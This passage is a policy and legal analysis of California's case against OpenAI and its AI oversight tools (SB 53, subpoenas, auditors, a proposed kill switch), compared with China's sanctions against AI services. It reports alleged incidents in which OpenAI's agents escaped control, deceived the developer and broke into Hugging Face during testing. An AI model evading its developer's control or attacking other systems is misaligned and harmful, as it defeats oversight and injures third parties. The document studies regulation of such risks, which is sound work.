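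The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is an obstacle, although the law's list of ways a catastrophe could arise includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Bonta would have had an arguable case that OpenAI should have reported the incident. But Cal OES, the office that receives the reports, had already said publicly that the law did not require a report, and OpenAI's lawyers would have quoted Snow in their reply.

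The definition of an incident explains why there is no claim about reporting, but not why there are no other claims under SB 53. The law separately penalizes a developer that breaks its own frontier AI framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges similar failures, saying that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 also requires the framework to cover risks from models used inside the company, including models that get around oversight.

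The UCL is still a better tool than SB 53 for the attorney general here. Under SB 53, he would have to prove that OpenAI broke its published framework, not just some other internal policy, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how much room the framework's wording leaves for interpretation. SB 53's good-faith exemption could also protect OpenAI's statements. Under the UCL, the state needs to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, and it can win an injunction.

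State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. If he is right, the state could have acted under a law written for this danger instead of relying on laws written for problems such as misleading advertisements and polluted streams. The Trump administration has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, but a suit under these general laws is harder to attack because they also apply to other businesses.

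### The subpoena and its limits

Bonta's lawyers plead their facts "on information and belief", meaning they believe the facts to be true but do not know them first-hand. The wording is common, but here it also reflects how little OpenAI had given them. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

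If this account is accurate, the state has learned from its subpoenas how many times OpenAI lost control of its agents but not what happened in most of those cases. In July KQED wrote that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Bonta's office told reporters that it does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

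California's attorney general cannot fine a company for resisting an investigative subpoena. The company can object that the demand is too broad, covers confidential communications with lawyers or would expose trade secrets. It can also hand over very little and say that it is still searching. To force compliance, the attorney general has to petition a superior court, where a judge checks that his office has authority to investigate the matter, that the demand is reasonably specific and that the material is relevant. If the judge is satisfied, the court orders the company to comply and can hold it in contempt if it still refuses.

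The EU's rules are stricter at this stage, at least on paper, because the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer. In California, a company that is slow to answer a subpoena risks bad publicity and a court order to comply.

Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena. A petition to enforce the subpoena would have given him documents at best. Suing gave him access to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other, and let him seek remedies at the same time.

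### What discovery could add

California's discovery rules let the state send its first written demands ten days after it serves the summons. It can ask for internal messages, test logs and incident reports, require written answers under oath, and question engineers and managers under oath. It can also make OpenAI choose someone to testify on its behalf about a given subject, such as how the company monitored agents in May. This would be the most direct way to find out who saw the early warnings.

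OpenAI can still withhold its lawyers' advice, and the judge will probably let it keep trade secrets and security details out of public view. But the penalties for obstruction are more serious than during an investigation. A judge can order the company to pay the state's legal costs, bar it from using certain evidence or, in a serious case, treat a disputed fact as proved. For example, if OpenAI refused to produce its records of the 80 incidents, the judge could eventually assume that the state's account of those records is correct, which would hurt OpenAI much more than a fine for late documents.

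Discovery might let California test a model, which SB 53 does not. The discovery rules let a party inspect, copy, test or sample electronic material that the other side holds. The state could ask to rerun the July evaluation in a secure environment, or to examine the unreleased model that took part. OpenAI would certainly object on grounds of secrecy, and also of safety, since the dispute is about what this model does during tests. No California court is known to have ordered a developer to open a frontier model to the state, so the outcome is hard to predict. Even with such an order, Bonta would need people who could run the tests and explain the results to a judge.

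OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, amount to neither unfair competition nor a nuisance. Discovery normally continues while the judge considers that request, but disputes over confidentiality could delay the most useful documents for months. If those documents reveal something new, the state can amend its complaint, so it might later add a breach of SB 53 that Bonta could not prove in November.

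## California's technical staff, incident reports and outside auditors

California has a few new posts in two departments and plans to rely on private auditors for most of the technical work. It has no counterpart to the AI Office's safety unit to run the tests if a judge let Bonta's office examine one of OpenAI's models.

### Posts and money

The governor's budget proposal for the year from July 2026 requested staff for SB 53 at the Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, and at Cal OES. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 5 March, lists these requests alongside others for recent AI laws:

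| Department | Law | Posts | 2026–27 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million a year |
| Justice | AB 853, on disclosing AI-generated content | 4 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million a year |
| Cal OES | SB 53 | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 a year |
| Cal OES | AB 979, for a guide to AI cybersecurity | 2 | $717,000 | $463,000 in 2027–28 |

In the *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*, Assembly Democrats accepted all four requests. The plan was their position in the negotiations, not the final budget.

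The ten posts for SB 53 equal about a quarter of the headcount of the AI Office's safety unit, and some of them must go to lawyers. The agenda does not show how many of the eight posts at the Department of Justice are legal and how many are technical. The Department of Technology, which advises the legislature each year on whether SB 53's definitions still fit, has no item on the agenda.

Another request on the same agenda helps estimate how many cases eight people could handle. The Department of Justice asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary to fight illegal online gambling, at $1.1 million a year including outside consultants. It expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, the SB 53 team could run perhaps two to five cases at once if it did nothing else. But the SB 53 request comes to $275,000 per post, compared with about $367,000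 for the gambling request, which leaves less for expert witnesses. A dispute over what a frontier model can do would need more of them than a gambling case.

The Unfair Competition Law Fund pays for consumer-protection cases with penalties from earlier ones. The state has lent $280 million from the fund to the general budget and expects repayment around 2027–28. In March the committee projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27, the year Bonta sued OpenAI. The SB 53 posts are funded from the general budget, so this shortage does not affect them directly, but it limits how much the attorney general can add from his own resources.

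Cal OES's request was added late because the legislature decided only in the bill's last weeks that the office would receive the incident reports. Earlier cost estimates therefore left it out. The proposed budget includes 1,914 posts for Cal OES, most of them for disasters, grants and emergency communications.

### The attorney general's AI programme and Grok

Attorney General Bonta announced an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" in an interview on 17 February 2026, published as Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He said his office was "beefing up" its in-house expertise. The legislature was then considering a bill to require such a programme. The programme's size is hard to establish. The closest public figure is the 12 posts that the Department of Justice requested for SB 53 and AB 853, if the programme uses them.

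Its first prominent case concerned Grok, the chatbot of xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Users were asking Grok to "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs. Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026) and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The letter demanded that the company stop creating or helping to create sexual images of children, or of adults who had not consented (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). It cited the UCL, a civil statute on sexually explicit deepfakes and two parts of the penal code, and gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem.

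A cease-and-desist letter is a warning without the force of a court order, and the company owes nothing merely for ignoring it. The letter puts the company on notice, which makes it harder to claim ignorance if the state later sues. Reuters reported that a month after the letter, Bonta's office was still talking to the company and seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped.

The attorney general's office moved quickly because the evidence was public. Grok's images were circulating on X. The office's announcement relied on news reports and an outside analysis of 20,000 images, and cited xAI's marketing of a "spicy mode". The lawyers did not need to know how the model worked, since the images were the violation. The office could have tested xAI's assurances with an ordinary account.

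That experience does not help much in assessing the risks SB 53 covers. Public models normally refuse to help with cyberattacks, so an investigator with an ordinary account learns how well the refusals work but little about what the model could do without them. OpenAI switched its filters off to measure hacking ability. Bonta's programme would also need access to a model with its filters off to check a developer's claim that the model lacks a dangerous skill.

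Bonta also described supervisory work to Reuters. After his office helped oversee OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, state authorities told the company that they had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products. They therefore had a relationship with OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, but still did not get full answers to the later subpoenas.

### What happens to an incident report

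Developers and members of the public send incident reports through a secure portal on Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The centre, which Cal OES oversees, deals with cyber threats to the state. SB 53 requires only four things in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description in plain language, and whether the developer was using the model internally. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the 24-hour warning goes to the appropriate authorities, so the police might hear before Cal OES does.

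The largest developers use the same portal to submit summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The default is every three months, but developers can set "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must restrict access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

In practice, the people in the two new posts and their colleagues at the cybersecurity centre will probably read the incident reports. The budget request justifies the posts as necessary to set up the reporting channels and does not mention analysing the reports. Staff with a background in cybersecurity could assess an account of stolen model weights fairly well, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. That part of the definition might have covered the Hugging Face incident.

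Cal OES may also share a report with an appropriate state agency, which could include the attorney general. It must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It does not have to tell the attorney general about a report that suggests a violation. The reports are also exempt from the Public Records Act, the California law that lets anyone request government documents. Outside groups like the Midas Project, which based its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex on published documents, therefore cannot do the same with incident reports.

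The law lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the state's reporting rules or stricter, in which case a developer could comply with the federal version instead. In September, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, so Cal OES had no such law to designate.

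From 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents every year, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The report goes to the legislature and the governor. The statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack requires it to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar annual report about whistleblowers.

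The first Cal OES report may contain very little. The agency's deputy director has said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, and the 80 or more losses of control OpenAI admitted to came to light through the attorney general's inquiry. A total of zero or one incidents for 2026 would be consistent with the law, but legislators would learn almost nothing from it about how often models escape. If there are a few reports, keeping them anonymous will be difficult, because only a handful of companies are large enough to file them and most serious incidents reach the press.

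### No right to test a model

SB 53 does not give the attorney general or Cal OES the right to test a frontier model. They cannot demand special access to a model, a copy of its weights or permission to attend the developer's own tests. Cal OES also cannot compel a developer to answer follow-up questions about a report that lacks detail. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but his dispute with OpenAI shows that a company can hand over little until a court intervenes.

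The omission follows from the law's design, which "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put it. Because SB 53 sets no technical standard, California has less need to test models. But proving some violations of the law, such as a false statement about what a model can do, would require testing.

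### Borrowing expertise from auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that would let California use private expertise. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) describes both as part of a plan for independent oversight.

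On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to implement them faster. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees much of the state's internal administration, must publish its requirements and criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). GovOps will decide who qualifies, and the state is unlikely to have an approved verifier before mid-2027.

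The order also asked GovOps and Cal OES to recommend by 16 November whether to change the law in four ways:

- place a verification organisation inside each frontier laboratory to carry out regular audits
- require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already owe
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models and have a verifier check regularly that it works
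- extend the definition of a critical safety incident to losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack

Several of these ideas were in the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a shutdown capability, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order has the state study whether to require verification of a safety framework, which implies that developers can decline it for now.

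Newsom appointed four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who works on legal and regulatory design for AI; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies technology governance. They are qualified to design an oversight system, and the governor's office said they would consult technical researchers. But they advised on only one report, and the state still has to find permanent staff who can tell a competent verifier from a poor one.

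### What an auditor's finding is worth

The governor's summary of SB 813 mentions no special legal status for a verifier's conclusions. Without that status, a finding would be ordinary evidence. A judge could reject it, the other side could question the auditor about the tests, and the state could not normally rely on a report without the auditor's testimony.

Even so, an adverse finding could give the attorney general technical evidence he lacks, from someone who had access to the model. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about whether the model could work on its own for long periods. An independent assessment from before the release would have been better evidence than OpenAI's own judgement or the Midas Project's inferences from other models.

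A favourable audit finding would strongly support a developer's good-faith defence against a charge of making a false statement. It would give less protection to a company that broke its own framework, because SB 53 allows no good-faith defence for that violation. Ignoring an auditor's warning would weaken the defence considerably. Developers might therefore ask their lawyers to commission the audits, and then argue that the results are confidential legal advice.

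### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The main objection to private auditors is that they need the companies' goodwill. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they can keep working together. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him in its account of the recommendations GovOps published on 18 November. Even an honest auditor may agree to a narrower scope or a gentler summary. METR and Redwood Research had accepted limits on what they examined after the Hugging Face attack.

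The November report proposes that the state license verification organisations, with the power to revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or technical competence. It also suggests that officials, rather than developers, might assign the evaluations. Developers would still pay, through a proposed surcharge on the fees they pay auditors.

Having the state assign auditors would help more than licensing them. Licensing addresses serious misconduct, but a regulator would struggle to prove that an auditor had been slightly too lenient. If the state chooses the auditor, a developer cannot reward a lenient one with the next contract. The pressure Saurous described would persist, however, if developers could still decide how much each auditor sees. A law would also have to set the level of access, and the state would have to know what access a proper test requires.

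Assigning auditors also works only if there are enough of them to choose from. Few organisations can test frontier models, and some of them already work for the European Commission. The governor's office wants independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That would need far more testers than investigating a single incident. Strict rules on independence would shrink the pool further, as they do for the Commission.

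California could avoid some of these problems by hiring testers directly, as the UK government has done at AISI. But it would be competing for them with companies that pay far more, and its current SB 53 budget is less than $3 million a year across both departments. Licensed auditors are probably the faster route, though the state would still need a small technical team to set the auditors' tests and check their results.

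### Emergency shutdown and CalCompute

Beyond auditing, the November recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards and let it limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, show that they can shut their models down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

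These proposals are not yet law. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, so the proposals could still advance if legislators miss Newsom's deadline.

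A shutdown power would require quicker technical judgement than anything else California has considered. An official would have to decide within hours whether a system posed an imminent danger, probably relying on the developer's own account. In the Hugging Face case, the power might have come too late to stop the attack, since the state alleges that OpenAI did not notice it on its own. If the 48-hour reporting deadline ran from the day Hugging Face told the company, Cal OES would have received the report after the attack was over. The state could still have stopped further tests until OpenAI fixed the environment, which it cannot do now.

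CalCompute, the public cloud that SB 53 provides for, is further off. A consortium within GovOps has until 1 January 2027 to deliver a framework for it, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the law made even that work conditional on funding. The proposed surcharge on auditors' fees would provide some money, but it would also make audits more expensive, and as long as audits are voluntary, only companies that choose to be audited would pay it.

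CalCompute is meant to give researchers and others fair access to computing power. It could help academics develop tests on models whose weights are public, and train some of the people the state will need. It would be of little help in investigating OpenAI or Anthropic, because the state could not run their most capable models on its own machines unless the companies or a court gave it the weights.

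## China's sanctions: the amended Cybersecurity Law and the campaigns against AI services

Chinese regulators can already close an AI service, while Governor Newsom wants California to be able to shut down a dangerous AI system. Each year, Chinese regulators act against thousands of products, such as apps that "undress" people in photographs. Fines play a smaller part. The highest fixed fine in the Cybersecurity Law, the statute regulators rely on most, is RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million).

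### From a private talk to a revoked licence

The mildest measure is the regulatory talk (*yuetan*), to which officials summon a company's legal representative or chief executive. Article 58 of the law lets provincial and national authorities do this when a network poses "relatively significant security risks" or an incident has occurred, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The authorities do not have to show that the company broke a rule, but the company must make the changes they ask for. The CAC often holds a talk before it imposes a formal penalty, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem, according to Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments*.

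The formal measures become harsher in roughly this order:

| Measure | Article of the Cybersecurity Law | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Order to correct, with a warning | 61 and 69 | The company neglected network security or let prohibited content spread |
| Public criticism | 69 | The company let prohibited content spread |
| Removal from app stores | 50 | The store knows that the app contains malicious programs or prohibited content |
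| Suspension of business, or closure of a site or app | 69 | The company refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious |
| Revocation of a permit or of the business licence | 69 | The same |

An app store that knows an app breaks the rules must stop distributing it, and Article 69 penalises a store that doesn't. A notice from the regulator gives the store that knowledge, so officials can get an app removed without first completing a case against its developer.

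The legislature wrote Article 69 for platforms that carry other people's posts, but chatbots generate new content. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI address this by making the provider responsible for generated content as if it were the author. Their penalty clause, Article 21, mostly refers regulators to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

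Article 21 has no fine of its own. The April 2023 draft included one of up to RMB 100,000, but the CAC dropped it from the final text. The State Council, China's cabinet, generally limits the fines that ministries can create in their own rules to that amount, so to fine an AI company more, regulators have to find a breach of a law or regulation from a higher body.

### The fines in the amended law

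The original Cybersecurity Law had little to frighten a large company. A platform that refused to remove prohibited content faced a fine of at most RMB 500,000. The law took effect in 2017 and did not change until 1 January 2026, when a 14-article amendment came into force, as Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes. The amendment raised the maximum for that breach twentyfold. The fines now have these tiers:

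| Who pays, and for what | First finding | Refusal to correct, or actual harm | Severe consequences | Exceptionally severe consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that neglects network security or incident response (Article 61) | RMB 10,000–50,000, optional | RMB 50,000–500,000 | RMB 500,000–2 million | RMB 2–10 million |
| Company that fails to stop prohibited content (Article 69) | RMB 50,000–500,000, optional | RMB 500,000–2 million, also in any serious case | – | RMB 2–10 million, plus measures such as suspension or loss of licence |
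| Managers responsible, in an Article 61 case | None | RMB 10,000–100,000 | RMB 50,000–200,000 | RMB 200,000–1 million |
| Managers responsible, in an Article 69 case | None | RMB 50,000–200,000, also in any serious case | – | RMB 200,000–1 million |

A company that promptly corrects a first breach may pay nothing. Regulators can also reduce a penalty if the company cooperates, or waive it for a first violation that did little harm, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They reserve the top tier of penalties for disasters. Article 61 gives the example of critical information infrastructure, such as the networks of power companies and banks, losing its main functions. A serious near miss would probably fall well short of that tier.

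The Chinese law fines individual managers, whereas SB 53 and Article 101 of the AI Act do not penalise individuals. An executive at a leading AI company could easily afford a fine of a million yuan (about $147,000), but a personal penalty may harm their career more than their finances. Under Article 66, the police can also detain people for up to 15 days for breaking into networks or supplying tools to do so, even when the conduct is not a crime.

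### DiDi and the law on personal data

The Cybersecurity Law refers violations of personal-data rights to other statutes. The most important is the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, which has a much higher maximum fine. In serious cases, regulators can fine a company up to RMB 50 million or 5 percent of its previous year's turnover. They can also ban the managers responsible from senior posts for a period.

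The case of DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, shows what regulators can do with such a law. The company listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped DiDi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove DiDi's main app. Officials from seven government departments then moved into the company's offices.

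A year later, on 21 July 2022, the CAC fined DiDi RMB 8.026 billion, about 4.6 percent of its 2021 revenue, and fined its chairman and its president RMB 1 million each. It had found 16 kinds of violation, involving about 64.7 billion records that included face data, passengers' home addresses and screenshots from their phones. The app returned to the stores in January 2023, after 18 months. That absence may well have cost DiDi more than the fine, because rivals could sign up new customers while DiDi could not.

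DiDi's fine was about 800 times the highest amount the Cybersecurity Law now allows in a content or network-security case. Regulators could count the company's violations only because they spent months inside it with access to its databases. They had the staff to do this for one company that had angered the government, but it is harder to imagine them doing it routinely.

AI companies also collect personal data, so they could face the same law. In May 2025 China's National Cybersecurity Information Center publicly named 35 apps for collecting users' data illegally, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). The apps included the chatbots of Zhipu and Moonshot AI, two of the country's leading model developers. The center had found the violations in a single app store within a month.

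Penalties in data cases are usually much milder than DiDi's. In an article on the news site Huanqiu, Jin Xin describes a Beijing company whose app recorded which other apps its users installed and deleted, even when the app was not in use. It also demanded unnecessary access to phone storage when users uploaded pictures for its AI avatar feature. Regulators warned and fined the company and ordered it to correct these practices. The article does not name the company or give the amount of the fine.

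### The 2025 campaign

Much of the enforcement against AI services happens through campaigns. The CAC runs a series called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), in which it announces a list of problems, gives its local offices and the platforms a few months to deal with them, and then publishes the totals. In April 2025 it started a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase covered AI products and how their providers managed training data, safety and labelling. The second targeted uses of AI such as spreading rumours and impersonating others.

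CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that by 20 June the authorities had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including web applications, AI agents and mini-programs (small apps that run inside larger ones). They had also removed more than 960,000 items of content and shut down over 3,700 accounts. Digital Policy Alert's *China* adds that the local offices cut off the marketing channels of non-compliant products. This is a sensible way to target a small "undressing" app, whose developer can rename and relaunch it but still needs advertising to find customers.

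Shanghai's office made unregistered AI services one of its six targets. A week before the national figures came out, it had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents and penalised more than 1,400 accounts, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the CAC counted in the same way, Shanghai accounted for about 85 percent of the items removed nationwide. The share is high partly because the office directed three large platforms, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, to clean up. The totals therefore probably reflect where the big platforms are and how each office counts, and they are a poor guide to how many developers break the rules.

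A missing registration is easy to prove, and the provider cannot claim that the wording is ambiguous, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. Other agencies pursued similarly visible violations that year. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) notes that Beijing's market regulator brought its first case over AI-forged images of celebrities in advertising. Jiang's *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (2025) reports that by mid-November platforms had punished more than 11,000 accounts for impersonating public figures.

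### The 2026 campaign

The CAC began the next campaign on 30 April 2026 and extended it to four months. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* reports that the CAC coordinated it with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies. Each phase had seven targets, which HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists. The first phase covered:

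- providers that had not registered their models
- platforms with weak safety and content filters
- unsafe training data
- data poisoning, in which someone plants material in training data to change how a model behaves
- missing labels on AI-generated content
- illegal uses of AI, such as cloning a face or voice without permission
- poor safety management of open-source models

The second phase returned to content, covering falsehoods, impersonation, violence and vulgarity, harm to minors, fake accounts run by AI, and non-compliant apps. It also included what the CAC calls "digital swill", which is low-quality, mass-produced AI material such as videos that rewrite classic novels with absurd plots.

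etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* gives the results of the first phase, and Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives those of the second. Two narrower crackdowns dealt with unlabelled AI content, in TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026), and with AI impersonation of public figures, in ITHome's *网信部门整治 AI 假冒公众人物* (2026). The totals, most of them rounded down, are:

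| Campaign | AI products, sites or apps | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| Unlabelled content, February 2026 | – | 543,000 | 13,421 |
| 2026, first phase | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase, to early September | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |
| Impersonation, November 2026 | – | 47,000 | 3,961 |

Between the first phases of the two campaigns, the number of products rose fourfold and the number of items sixfold. The Chinese notices use the verb *chuzhi*, "deal with", for products, which can mean anything from an order to correct to closure. They do not break down the product figure or give the amount of any fines.

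The local offices did some technical work. The Beijing office combined checks by the platforms, its own patrols, automated screening and tips from the public, and removed a batch of AI apps. The Zhejiang office examined how well models filtered content and whether their training data was safe or had been poisoned. It then made companies improve how well their filters detect meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check that a change has not brought back an old fault. Xinhua reports that in the second phase the Zhejiang office advised each of the main platforms on its own problems. The CAC also opened a special channel for public complaints about AI.

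Platforms and developers did much of the remaining enforcement work. Huawei's app store now checks registration and labelling, so an unregistered service can fail the check before an official has looked at it. Checks like this let regulators reach thousands of small developers through a few app stores. Leading model developers have to run their own controls, which regulators know about largely from what the companies tell them.

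The published cases include few details. In its September notice, the CAC partly masked the names of all accounts and of four services whose AI agents had produced pornographic material or other content harmful to minors. It said that services that refused to make corrections would face a warning, a fine, removal or closure. In late September it ordered another two-month campaign, against fake personas in short videos, with AI impersonation among its five targets.

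### Rules for human-like AI

China's interim measures for AI services that imitate people, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC issued them jointly with the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The law firm Merits & Tree summarises the main duties in its July 2026 AI monthly. Providers may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, design products to replace real relationships, or encourage dependence. They also may not use someone's illness or age to push them into unreasonable purchases. Minors and older people get special protection.

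Large companies started to withdraw features before the measures took effect. That month the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable humanlike custom agents (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). Disabling them was probably cheaper than checking each one, because users can create huge numbers of them. The withdrawals therefore affected the market more than any fine under the measures could have, and no official had to prove a violation. The withdrawals may also have removed many harmless agents.

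The measures are among the few Chinese AI rules that cover how a system behaves towards its user over time, as well as what it produces in a single answer. Behaviour over time would be harder for a regulator to check, because signs that a system encourages dependence may appear only over weeks of conversation or in the company's own data on how long people stay.

According to Merits & Tree, a provider of human-like AI services cannot reduce its responsibility for a defect, a data leak or an algorithm's error by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour". The rule currently applies only to these services. If China extended it to agents in general, a developer could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody had told its models to break into another company.

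### Catastrophic risk in the record

The sanctions in these campaigns concerned content, personal data, labels and registration. None concerned a catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control.

The 2026 campaign came closest to addressing frontier risk in its first phase, which covered data poisoning and the safety of open-source models. Poisoned data can give a model a hidden fault that someone can later exploit, and developers cannot control a model once anyone can download its weights. Among the published results, the removal of nine open-source datasets seems closest to these targets. Some companies also reported measures relevant to frontier risk. According to etnet, MiniMax blocks attempts to use its models to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek screens its data for samples that could secretly manipulate a model. The CAC praised these measures but announced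 no penalty for developers that lacked them.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has the same gap. The new Article 20 says that the state will strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment" for AI and support research, computing power and training data, but none of the penalty provisions refers to that article. A regulator could try Article 29, which forbids intrusion into other people's networks, with fines of up to RMB 1 million for an organisation, or Article 27, which requires network operators to report cybersecurity incidents. Both deal with an attack that has already happened. Only the regulatory talk under Article 58 clearly lets officials act on a risk alone, and it carries no fine.

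Most of the sanctions would also do little about an open-weight model. On 17 July 2026, during the second half of the campaign, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Merits & Tree describes as the largest open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The CAC could close Moonshot's chatbot and have its app removed within days, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, in China or abroad. To be of much use against models like this, a sanction has to come before release or be severe enough to make the next developer more careful.

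### Two readings of the record

On one reading, discretion makes the Chinese system strong. Officials can call in a company without alleging a breach, choose among a dozen measures and decide whether a case is "serious". A developer cannot treat RMB 10 million as the price of breaking the rules, because it cannot predict which measure or law regulators will use. DiDi was removed from app stores within four days of its New York listing, while California took four months to file a court complaint after the Hugging Face break-in. ByteDance and Alibaba also withdrew human-like agents before anyone had penalised them, which fits this reading.

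The published record may also leave out the most serious interventions. When the CAC fined DiDi, it said that the company's handling of data had seriously threatened national security, but it kept the details secret. It might be similarly secretive about a dangerous frontier model and talk to the developer privately without announcing it, so the lack of a published sanction does not prove that regulators have ignored the danger.

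The other reading, that the regulators have left frontier risk unpoliced, has more evidence behind it. The CAC publishes cases to warn others, as its September notice says, and a secret sanction warns only one company. The CAC also announces its targets before each campaign, and none of the 14 items on its 2026 lists mentioned biological weapons, loss of control or dangerous capabilities. When a campaign is judged by items removed and accounts closed, a local office has little reason to spend months on one model that has not yet harmed anyone.

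Discretion also makes it harder for the authorities to learn about hidden problems. A developer that finds a model escaped during its own tests has to guess how they will respond to a report. The rules on leniency offer some reassurance, but after the DiDi case a company may prefer to fix the fault and say nothing. California and the EU have the same problem to some extent, though developers there can at least read the maximum fine in the statute and contest a penalty in an independent court.

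Economic policy also affects how officials use their discretion. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how China's leaders grew more confident after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, inviting AI pioneers to high-level Communist Party meetings and urging local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Local governments now compete to attract the industry. In July 2026, while the CAC's campaign was running, Wuhan proposed subsidies for companies that build AI agents, and Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, published draft rules to promote its AI industry. Such a city would harm its own economy by suspending its best-known AI company, but not by closing an anonymous "undressing" app.

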